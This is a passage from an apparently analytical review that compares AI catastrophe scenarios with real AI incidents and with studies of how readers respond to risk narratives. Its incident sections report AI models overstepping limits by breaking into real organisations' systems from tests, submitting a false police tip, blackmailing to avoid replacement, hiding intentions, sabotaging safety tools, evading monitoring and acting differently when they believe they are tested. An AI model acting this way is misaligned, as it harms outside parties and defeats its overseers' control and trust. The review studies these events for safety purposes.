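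Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) concluded from this and later research that merely naming a possible outcome makes people think it is more likely, and that imagining or explaining it strengthens the effect.

But imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely only if the outcome is easy to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini, Donna Schwartzman and Kim Reynolds, students imagined catching an invented disease. Those who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

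None of these experiments involved AI, but if their findings apply to AI stories, the stories could distort how readers compare the risks. Most people can picture a pandemic because they have lived through one. An economy that humans have slowly lost control of is much harder to picture, so "Autonomous Economy" might make its ending seem less likely to some readers.

### Many routes to one outcome

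Writers of AI scenarios often reply that a story is only one of many ways to reach the same outcome. The reply is correct as far as it goes. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Each story is improbable, but a reader who dismissed the overall risk for that reason would be badly wrong. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who reason with scenarios are prone to this error. Such people tend to think an outcome that follows from a single chain of likely steps is more probable than one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan, even when the two are equally probable. A reader could therefore overestimate the probability of the catastrophe in the story and underestimate the total risk from all the others.

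Researchers doubt that the well-known stories cover every possible AI catastrophe. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses a survey that asked AI risk researchers to divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among five scenarios and "other". The median answer for "other" was 20 percent. They were also very unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 out of 7.

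The reply fails when all the routes share an unlikely step. If each of the ten routes needs an AI that can overpower its developers, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will build one, their combined probability can't be more than 5 percent. The reply also fails if the routes are versions of one story, or if each is so improbable that adding them up makes little difference. For example, a hundred routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to 0.01 percent.

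The overview's five stories share little except capable, widely used AI systems. Someone who doubts that AI systems will develop hidden goals still has no reason to dismiss "Bioterrorism", which doesn't depend on them. The ways a rogue AI might seize power are less independent of each other, because they all require a system with harmful goals and enough ability to pursue them against people's wishes. If either is unlikely, a rogue AI takeover is also unlikely, however many ways of seizing power someone imagines.

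### Scenarios with fewer details

One way to avoid the problem is to leave out most of the details. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described two broad ways of losing control. In one, AI systems get very good at achieving whatever people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but neglect what people actually want, such as less crime. In the other, some systems learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. They behave well until a war or some other shock causes many of them to fail together. Because the account has no characters and little plot, it covers many possible histories, including several like "Autonomous Economy". But it is also harder to picture, and it is harder to tell exactly when it has started to come true.

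In their 2023 paper on societal-scale risks, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell instead began with categories, sorting AI disasters by who was responsible and whether they meant any harm. Their six types include harm for which no one in particular is responsible, harm that the makers foresaw and ignored, and deliberate attacks by criminals or states. They then illustrated the types with stories, including one in which a company creates artificial hate speech to test a content filter and the hate speech gets out. Starting with categories makes gaps easier to notice, such as the overview's lack of a story about propaganda or permanent dictatorship.

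Martin's report includes a scenario called "Silent Strings", in which powerful groups use AI propaganda and surveillance to impose an ideology on the world. Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for how likely it is and for how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. Martin also rates whole categories, giving war high severity and moderate plausibility, and lasting totalitarianism low plausibility. He rates gradual social decay as the most plausible category but less severe, and considers war the biggest threat overall.

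These ratings show which stories Martin takes most seriously. But Martin says the scores come from intuition and doesn't specify what probability a 6 stands for, so two people could both choose 6 and disagree greatly about the risk.

Some planners would prefer not to assign probabilities to scenarios at all. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, sets out the argument that probabilities imply more precision than anyone has and can turn one scenario into a prediction when the purpose was to consider several. On this view, planners should treat all their scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each one, since the least likely may be the most dangerous. That could work for a company with four scenarios, but a government can't prepare equally for every AI catastrophe someone has imagined. Treating scenarios as equally likely is also a judgement about probability,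 and usually a poor one. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a web page for the Future of Life Institute, simply tells readers that its examples aren't necessarily the most likely risks.

### Flowcharts

Chin drew flowcharts instead of writing stories. There is one for each of six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each traces the steps from a hazard to the harm it could cause, and Chin discussed where people could intervene. The flowchart for gradual loss of control resembles "Autonomous Economy" but contains no selfish AI systems. People lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford what they need. Chin argues that because everyone wants capable AI, most of the remedies have to come later in the chain, such as making sure people have enough to live on. The comparison shows that part of the danger in "Autonomous Economy" doesn't depend on the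 doubtful argument about natural selection.

Chin based the flowchart for sudden loss of control on an invented scenario, and accepts that some people will find it unrealistic. Presenting the events in a flowchart doesn't make them any more probable.

Chin also pairs each risk with a historical event. For sudden loss of control, it is the 1973 military coup in Chile, where an elected government quickly lost power to an organisation that was supposed to obey it. The coup shows that this can happen when the organisation already has an army, but not how an AI would get the equivalent of one.

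### "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and describes events almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its research, and China steals one of its models. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that writes software better than any human, and by September it has one that outperforms human AI researchers. The company then finds evidence that this system is working against it.

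At that point the story splits in two. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps going because China is close behind, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds systems it can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The two endings make it obvious that people could have chosen differently, whereas the overview's stories have only one ending each.

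The plot was tested in about 25 exercises in which people played the companies and governments involved. Separate forecasts were published to support it, and prizes were offered for rival scenarios. A rival scenario lets readers see what would have to be different for events to go another way. Chris Leong wanted rival comparisons to play a similar role for analogies.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but they thought it somewhat more likely than not that this would happen later. Readers can easily miss this because the title names a year. The authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In late 2025, for example, they released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had. Forecasters should revise their forecasts in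 response to evidence, but the story still has its original dates, and someone who read it once may never see the revisions.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a long story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story, an AI called Sable deceives the company that made it, copies itself to other computers, and acquires money and human helpers. It later causes a pandemic that makes people depend on it, and humanity eventually dies out.

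Yudkowsky warned in *Conjunction Fallacy*, an earlier essay about the Istanbul forecasters, that extra details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. He also asked readers how many such details their favourite futurist adds. He and Soares accordingly don't claim that events will follow their plot. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose but not the moves.

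This repeats the argument about many routes, which would be a good one if the comparison held. People are confident about the outcome of the chess game because strong players have beaten weak ones countless times, but there is no similar record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The prediction therefore rests on the book's other arguments about what such an AI would want and be able to do, and the story of Sable can't add much to them.

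### Which scenarios can be proved wrong

The designs differ a great deal in what evidence could count against them.

| Scenario | Dates | Probabilities | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stories by Hendrycks and colleagues | None | None | Evidence that one of the steps doesn't follow |
| "What failure looks like" | None | None | Systems that go on serving people's real interests as society relies on them more |
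| Critch and Russell's stories | None | None | Evidence against a step; the categories themselves are hard to refute |
| Martin | None | Scores from 1 to 10 | Very little, because the scores don't stand for stated probabilities |
| "AI 2027" | Month by month | In separate forecasts | Missed dates, or events in a different order |
| Sable | None that the authors stand by | Near certainty about the ending | A superintelligence, built with current methods, that leaves people alive |
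| Flowcharts by Chin | None | None | Evidence that one of the arrows is wrong |

"AI 2027" is the easiest to prove wrong, which is a strength. But a missed date usually counts against a forecast without refuting it. Suppose a reader is undecided between two views. On one, there is a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and on the other there is a 10 percent chance. If it doesn't happen, the reader's confidence in the first view should fall from 50 percent to

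0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31%

If it does happen, it should rise to about 86 percent. Either result would be evidence about the speed of progress, but not much evidence about whether such an AI would then turn on its makers, which could be true or false at any speed.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim about the ending, but the only direct test is to build a superintelligence, which they want to prevent and which, if they are right, would leave nobody to record the result. Researchers can test some of the earlier steps more safely, for example by deliberately giving a model a hidden goal and checking whether further training removes it. The same experiment would bear on "Treacherous Turn". A story without dates can't fail as a forecast, but its author can say in advance which experimental result would make them give up one of its steps.

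## AI incidents since 2023 compared with the analogies and stories

When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their overview, they could cite many disasters in other industries but few accidents involving AI. More AI accidents had happened by late 2026, including several in which AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests. These accidents had some of the same organisational causes as Challenger and Chernobyl, but they did far less harm.

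### The flipped reward

The main AI accident in the 2023 overview happened at OpenAI, where Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. As they reported in 2019, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded most for the text people liked least. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural English, and the writing stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so soon almost all of the model's output was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

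The raters had no way to stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota assembly line, which is similar to the rule that lets a junior sailor stop a landing on an aircraft carrier. The accident is a good example of how a tiny mistake can turn a goal into its opposite. But it harmed nobody outside the laboratory, so it provides little evidence of how bad an AI accident could be.

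### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its model, Claude, broke into real organisations' systems.

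In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into an invented target's network. Anthropic told it that the network was a simulation with no internet access. But the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, and neither company knew this.

Anthropic added a fourth case that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four cases took place in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models behaved differently:

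- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the invented one. It got into a database of the company's records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
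- An unreleased research model attacked an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other models, or tried to hide its actions.

The break-ins took months to come to light. The January case was revealed in August, and the others, which began in April, on 24 July. Two of the three organisations in the July report had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. Anthropic's first search also missed the January case, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

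In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious actions on real websites, several of them run by US government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks on random web pages and carry them out. It submitted an invented tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only in October. The tip had gone to spam,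 so no detective spent time on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its July review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes that followed. The company built software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It asked outside testers to check that each environment was sealed and that the model could complete the task without leaving it. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations after the October findings. The false tip came before all these measures, so it isn't evidence that they failed.

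### A revised explanation

In July Anthropic said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was simulated.

By September Anthropic had changed its view and also blamed the models' behaviour, citing recklessness and reasoning that was biased towards carrying on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When researchers later reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

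The official explanation of Chernobyl changed in a similar way. The IAEA's advisers took six years to move much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, while Anthropic corrected itself in about six weeks. In both cases, the first explanation was more comfortable for the people who had built the system.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the test environment and not to "a model deciding to break out". The test environment explains how the models reached the internet, but a separate case suggests that it doesn't fully explain what they did there. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that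 affected real people and organisations.

### Where the accident pattern fits

The break-ins resemble the older accidents in several ways. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. Chernobyl's operators had also disconnected a safety system for a test, although that made no difference to the explosion.

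The false statement about internet access resembles the misleading light at Three Mile Island. The light showed only what the control system had ordered, and the instructions given to Claude described the network Anthropic thought it had asked for. Anthropic now wants testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

There were also warning signs. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, and staff had dismissed some flawed training tasks as false alarms. This is a little like the normalization of deviance at NASA. But Anthropic had also tried to fix the problem in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair.

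One decision about Mythos 5 is a closer match. Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another version without any of these tasks. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal range, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out the training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

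NASA had also accepted slightly worse results because they fell within a range it had come to expect. But Anthropic's choice looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. The company had weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy, and little evidence that the training would help.

Anthropic did better than the older industries at learning from someone else's accident. It began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the engineers who knew about the faults at Ignalina and Davis-Besse failed to get a useful warning to the plants that later had accidents.

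Anthropic also brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR received employee-level access to the company's systems. This is more than outsiders usually get, but METR depends on an agreement with the company it is investigating, whereas the Rogers Commission could question NASA's managers under oath.

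### What has no counterpart in a reactor or a rocket

Unlike a reactor, Mythos 5 produced an argument for continuing, based on a false claim about whether a test was real. The argument got past both the model's own caution and a monitor that Anthropic tested. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning along with them, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning.

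Researchers can also repeat an AI accident. Anthropic could build a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and run several models through it, whereas nobody could launch Challenger 150 times at different temperatures. Repeated runs let researchers count the cases that ended safely, which a list of disasters leaves out.

| Set of runs | Share with a break-in or other serious unauthorised action |
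|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review, all models | 6 of 141,006, or 0.004% |
| UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43, or 21% |
| Simulated repeat, Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Simulated repeat, Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Simulated repeat, Opus 5 | 31% |

The figures differ so much because they measure different things. The July review covered every run in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, though in most of those runs the model probably had little reason to. In the simulated repeats, an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. None of these figures is the rate in everyday use, but it is still useful to compare models within the same simulation, where the newer ones did much better.

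The AI incidents can therefore replace Challenger in one part of the overview's argument. They show that a developer that takes safety seriously can accidentally let a dangerous system loose, so readers don't have to assume that AI companies resemble NASA. They can't replace Chernobyl as an illustration of severity, because the known damage consisted of stolen login details, some exposed or deleted records, and cleanup costs. A more capable model with the same faults could do more harm, but how much more is still disputed.

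### "Weak Safety Culture"

In this story a risk officer resigns but can't criticise the company because of an agreement. In May 2024, eleven months after the overview appeared, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

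The story closely matches what happened at OpenAI, but such agreements are common in many industries, and OpenAI's apparently predated the overview. The story therefore described an existing practice rather than predicting a new one. The real case also differed from the story because Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", refused to sign and spoke publicly.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The story's chief executive refuses to take such a step. OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence against the plot than the agreements are for it, because the ending depends on executives who ignore warnings, and a company that acts on warnings has less criticism to silence. But this one decision doesn't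 show what OpenAI would do if the delay threatened its place in the market.

Anthropic also responded to the break-ins differently from the company in the story, which fixes one weakness and carries on. Anthropic changed its monitoring, its rules for partners and some of its training.

The theft at the end of the story partly matches a reported incident. TBPN Digest (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that hackers had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from four Mexican government agencies. The hackers took taxpayer and voter records, whereas the terrorists in the story take nuclear and biological secrets.

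### "Treacherous Turn"

The AI in this story behaves well in tests and badly once people trust it. In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic put models in invented workplaces where they could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in about 55 percent of cases when it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent when it stated that it was being tested. The story requires this difference in behaviour, but Anthropic had seen nothing like the blackmail in real use.

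The 2026 incidents suggest the opposite. In the simulated repeats, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did serious harm only after stating that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76 percent of the harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but not that the people were.

The two results may be compatible. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may assume it is allowed to attack. In both cases, test behaviour is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. But only the first case resembles the story, in which the AI deliberately deceives its testers. However, Anthropic found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state, so its claim to believe it was in a simulation may not have been entirely sincere.

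The story also depends on training producing a hidden goal by accident. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do either. This is better evidence than experiments in which researchers plant a harmful behaviour, but it wasn't quite an accident, because the researchers chose tasks on which the model could cheat and gave it information about how to do so.

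In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar experiment with 80 flawed tasks from its own training. The resulting model tried to get around monitoring to cheat. Its aim was a high score, and it did not pursue survival for its own sake as the AI in the story does.

### The other three stories

The recent finding closest to the "Bioterrorism" story comes from Anthropic's own tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. The extremists in the story need far more help, including a complete design and working laboratory instructions.

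"Automated Warfare" begins with armies that rely on AI for advice and later let it retaliate. In February 2026, according to TBPN Digest, Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in dispute over the use of Claude for autonomous lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. The dispute shows that whether to let AI make lethal decisions is now a practical question for militaries. It also involves negotiation with a supplier, which the armies in the story never face.

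The AI systems in "Autonomous Economy" become selfish because competition rewards selfishness. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although the model had earlier called price fixing unethical. This supports the idea that a system working for profit may break rules. It doesn't show that such systems will spread, and Anthropic treated the behaviour as a fault.

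| Story | Seen | Partly seen | Not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bioterrorism" | A group that wants mass death | A model that helps with weapons, in tests | An attack with a virus designed by AI |
| "Automated Warfare" | Armed forces that use AI models | Pressure to let AI choose targets | A war that automated retaliation starts |
| "Autonomous Economy" | Companies that give AI systems whole tasks | A system that breaks rules for profit, in a test | An economy that people can't take back |
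| "Weak Safety Culture" | Agreements that silence departing staff | Hackers who use a model to rob a government | Terrorists who use a model to steal weapons secrets |
| "Treacherous Turn" | Different behaviour when a model recognises a test | Hidden aims that emerge in training, in experiments | A system that secures its own hardware and turns on people |

### How much a match proves

The steps that have happened are mostly early ones, and the endings have not. A story with six steps, each 80 percent likely, has a 26 percent chance of coming true. If the first two steps happen, the chance rises to

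0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

That is a real increase, but it depends on the remaining steps being as likely as the early ones. If the last step has only a 1 percent chance, the story can't be more than 1 percent likely, however many other steps have happened.

A vague step is also easy to match with a real event. Suppose any of ten independent events would count as "a company ignores a safety warning", and each has a 20 percent chance of happening within three years. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent, so a match would be unsurprising. The shelved model is useful partly because it clearly doesn't match, and people looking for matches could easily leave it out.

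Public records are a poor basis for counting AI incidents because they depend on who looks and who publishes. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them, so a developer that never searched its records could appear to have had no incidents. METR (2026) searched, and its initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests. The AI Incident Database lists the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 break-ins separately, although both were disclosed in the same announcement. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts three break-ins in a single entry, which dates them to between April and July and so leaves out the January case.

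Companies also have mixed motives for disclosing incidents. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the suspicion that such disclosures are marketing, since they advertise how capable the models are. The suspicion is more plausible for the July announcement than for the September one, in which Anthropic withdrew its more flattering explanation and admitted a mistake in training.

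An incident that matches a story may not be independent of it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail in its tests to online text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive. Stories like "Treacherous Turn" are examples of such text. If Anthropic is right, models may have learned some of the behaviour that seems to confirm these stories from the stories themselves. Anthropic says it has since removed the blackmail behaviour from its newer models.

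## Experiments and surveys on how readers respond

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the stories in their 2023 overview help readers "conceptualize" a danger. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the overview's stories or analogies on readers. Researchers have tested other material about AI risk, including essays, headlines, videos and one story about a gradual loss of control.

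The results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. A reader may understand an argument better, worry more, give a higher probability of catastrophe, or become more willing to act, and any of these can happen without the others. Someone could follow every step of "Treacherous Turn", which is the story's purpose, yet decide that the plot is far-fetched and lower their estimate of the risk. Another reader could be badly frightened by "Bioterrorism" but unable to explain what the AI model contributed to the attack.

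### Understanding

Hardly any studies have measured understanding, the effect that the overview claims for its stories. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes one attempt. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, asked 250 people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, such as that its results are always accurate. Each person then read one of five short definitions of AI and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved on average, but only 21 percent said it had changed. Either a minority accounted for most of the improvement, or people are poor judges of what they have learned.

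Everyone in this pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the statements twice. The definitions were also only a sentence long. Following a six-step story about a rogue AI is a different task, and nobody seems to have tested how well readers do it.

### Concern

In 2016 Scott Alexander, who later helped to write "AI 2027", asked about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays. Four were about the dangers of advanced AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which essay they got. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

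The four AI essays did better than the placebo, but the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. This is a little surprising, because one was a long popular account, another was a list of questions and answers, and a third had an academic style that several readers complained about.

Alexander's readers were an unusual group, and 60 percent already knew the subject fairly well. They could also guess which answers the AI essays favoured, so some may have raised their scores out of politeness. More than a third did not return for the follow-up.

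Noah Wilson ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the overview's analogies and stories. A hundred Americans each read one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an argument about why AI systems might pursue dangerous goals, an analogy, or a story. The analogy, from Ajeya Cotra, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. In the story, companies train away each kind of misbehaviour they notice, so their AI systems learn to avoid getting caught. Eventually AI systems run businesses and military strategy, and nobody can switch them off. The plot resembles "Treacherous Turn" and "Autonomous Economy" combined.

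Overall, 79 percent of Wilson's participants said the text they read had made them more concerned. The story scored highest, averaging 1.88 on Wilson's scale, and the argument about goals scored lowest, at 1.24. But only 25 people read each text, and differences at least this large would appear about 18 percent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well.

The study had problems besides its sample size. Wilson asked participants how much the text had changed their concern, but not how concerned they were beforehand, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. The four texts also made different arguments, so even if the story had clearly done best, that would not have shown that its format was the reason.

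Some critics worry that writing about AI catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

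The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In one experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the effect did not recur in the next, larger experiment.

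This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about bias or misinformation. Extinction risk could still distract policymakers, since a minister may have time for only one AI bill. The experiments used headlines, and a long paper full of stories and disasters might have a stronger effect in either direction.

### Estimates of probability

In 2024 the research project AI Impacts ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

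That means roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 percent of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was one of the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but they rated it the third most compelling. They may have meant that it was clear, or that they agreed with it. Researchers who ask people how compelling a text is may therefore learn little about whether it changed anyone's mind about the risk.

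In its first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The numbers are small, but they suggest that including counterarguments, which the overview's stories lack, may matter more than which argument a writer chooses.

People also gave much lower estimates when they answered by choosing from buttons, which included options below 5 percent. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) conjectures that concrete scenarios produce different, and perhaps more realistic, judgements of risk than abstract lists do.

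*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a larger shift. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, showed each of 500 American and Dutch people one of ten articles or videos, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had more effect than articles.

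This study had no control group. Participants answered the same question twice in one sitting, with a warning about AI in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Georgiadis also counted how many people became more aware of the risk, but her method treated a lower estimate as no change. Some people would probably have given a slightly higher number the second time regardless of what they had watched, and her method would have counted them as more aware.

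In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then interviewed him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave both before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

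The event was less persuasive than the change in the median suggests. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. But the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned more, or the experts may have been better able to judge Kestin's counterarguments, but ten experts are too few to tell.

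Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as likely under a tendency to move upwards as under equal chances of rising and falling, which makes chance a poor explanation. But politeness towards the speaker would move people upwards just as persuasion would, and the calculation can't separate the two effects. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

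Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a vivid scenario on people who work in AI. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Each participant was to read one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the problem of giving machines the right goals
- an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies
- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
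- a WIRED article about AI misuse, which did not mention extinction

Field asked participants to rate nine statements before and after reading, not to give probabilities. One statement was that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Participants' views changed little, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. One participant dismissed the text they had read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

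Field suggests that experts have firm worldviews that a short reading doesn't shift. This may be true, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Groups of that size give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is much larger than the usual difference between two persuasive texts. The scenario could have had a useful effect that the study was unlikely to detect.

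### Support for policies and willingness to act

A story can make a danger feel closer without changing what people want to do about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same general subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

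The table shows how much more effect the personal story had, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with a ready-made story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt: science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the issue felt: satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
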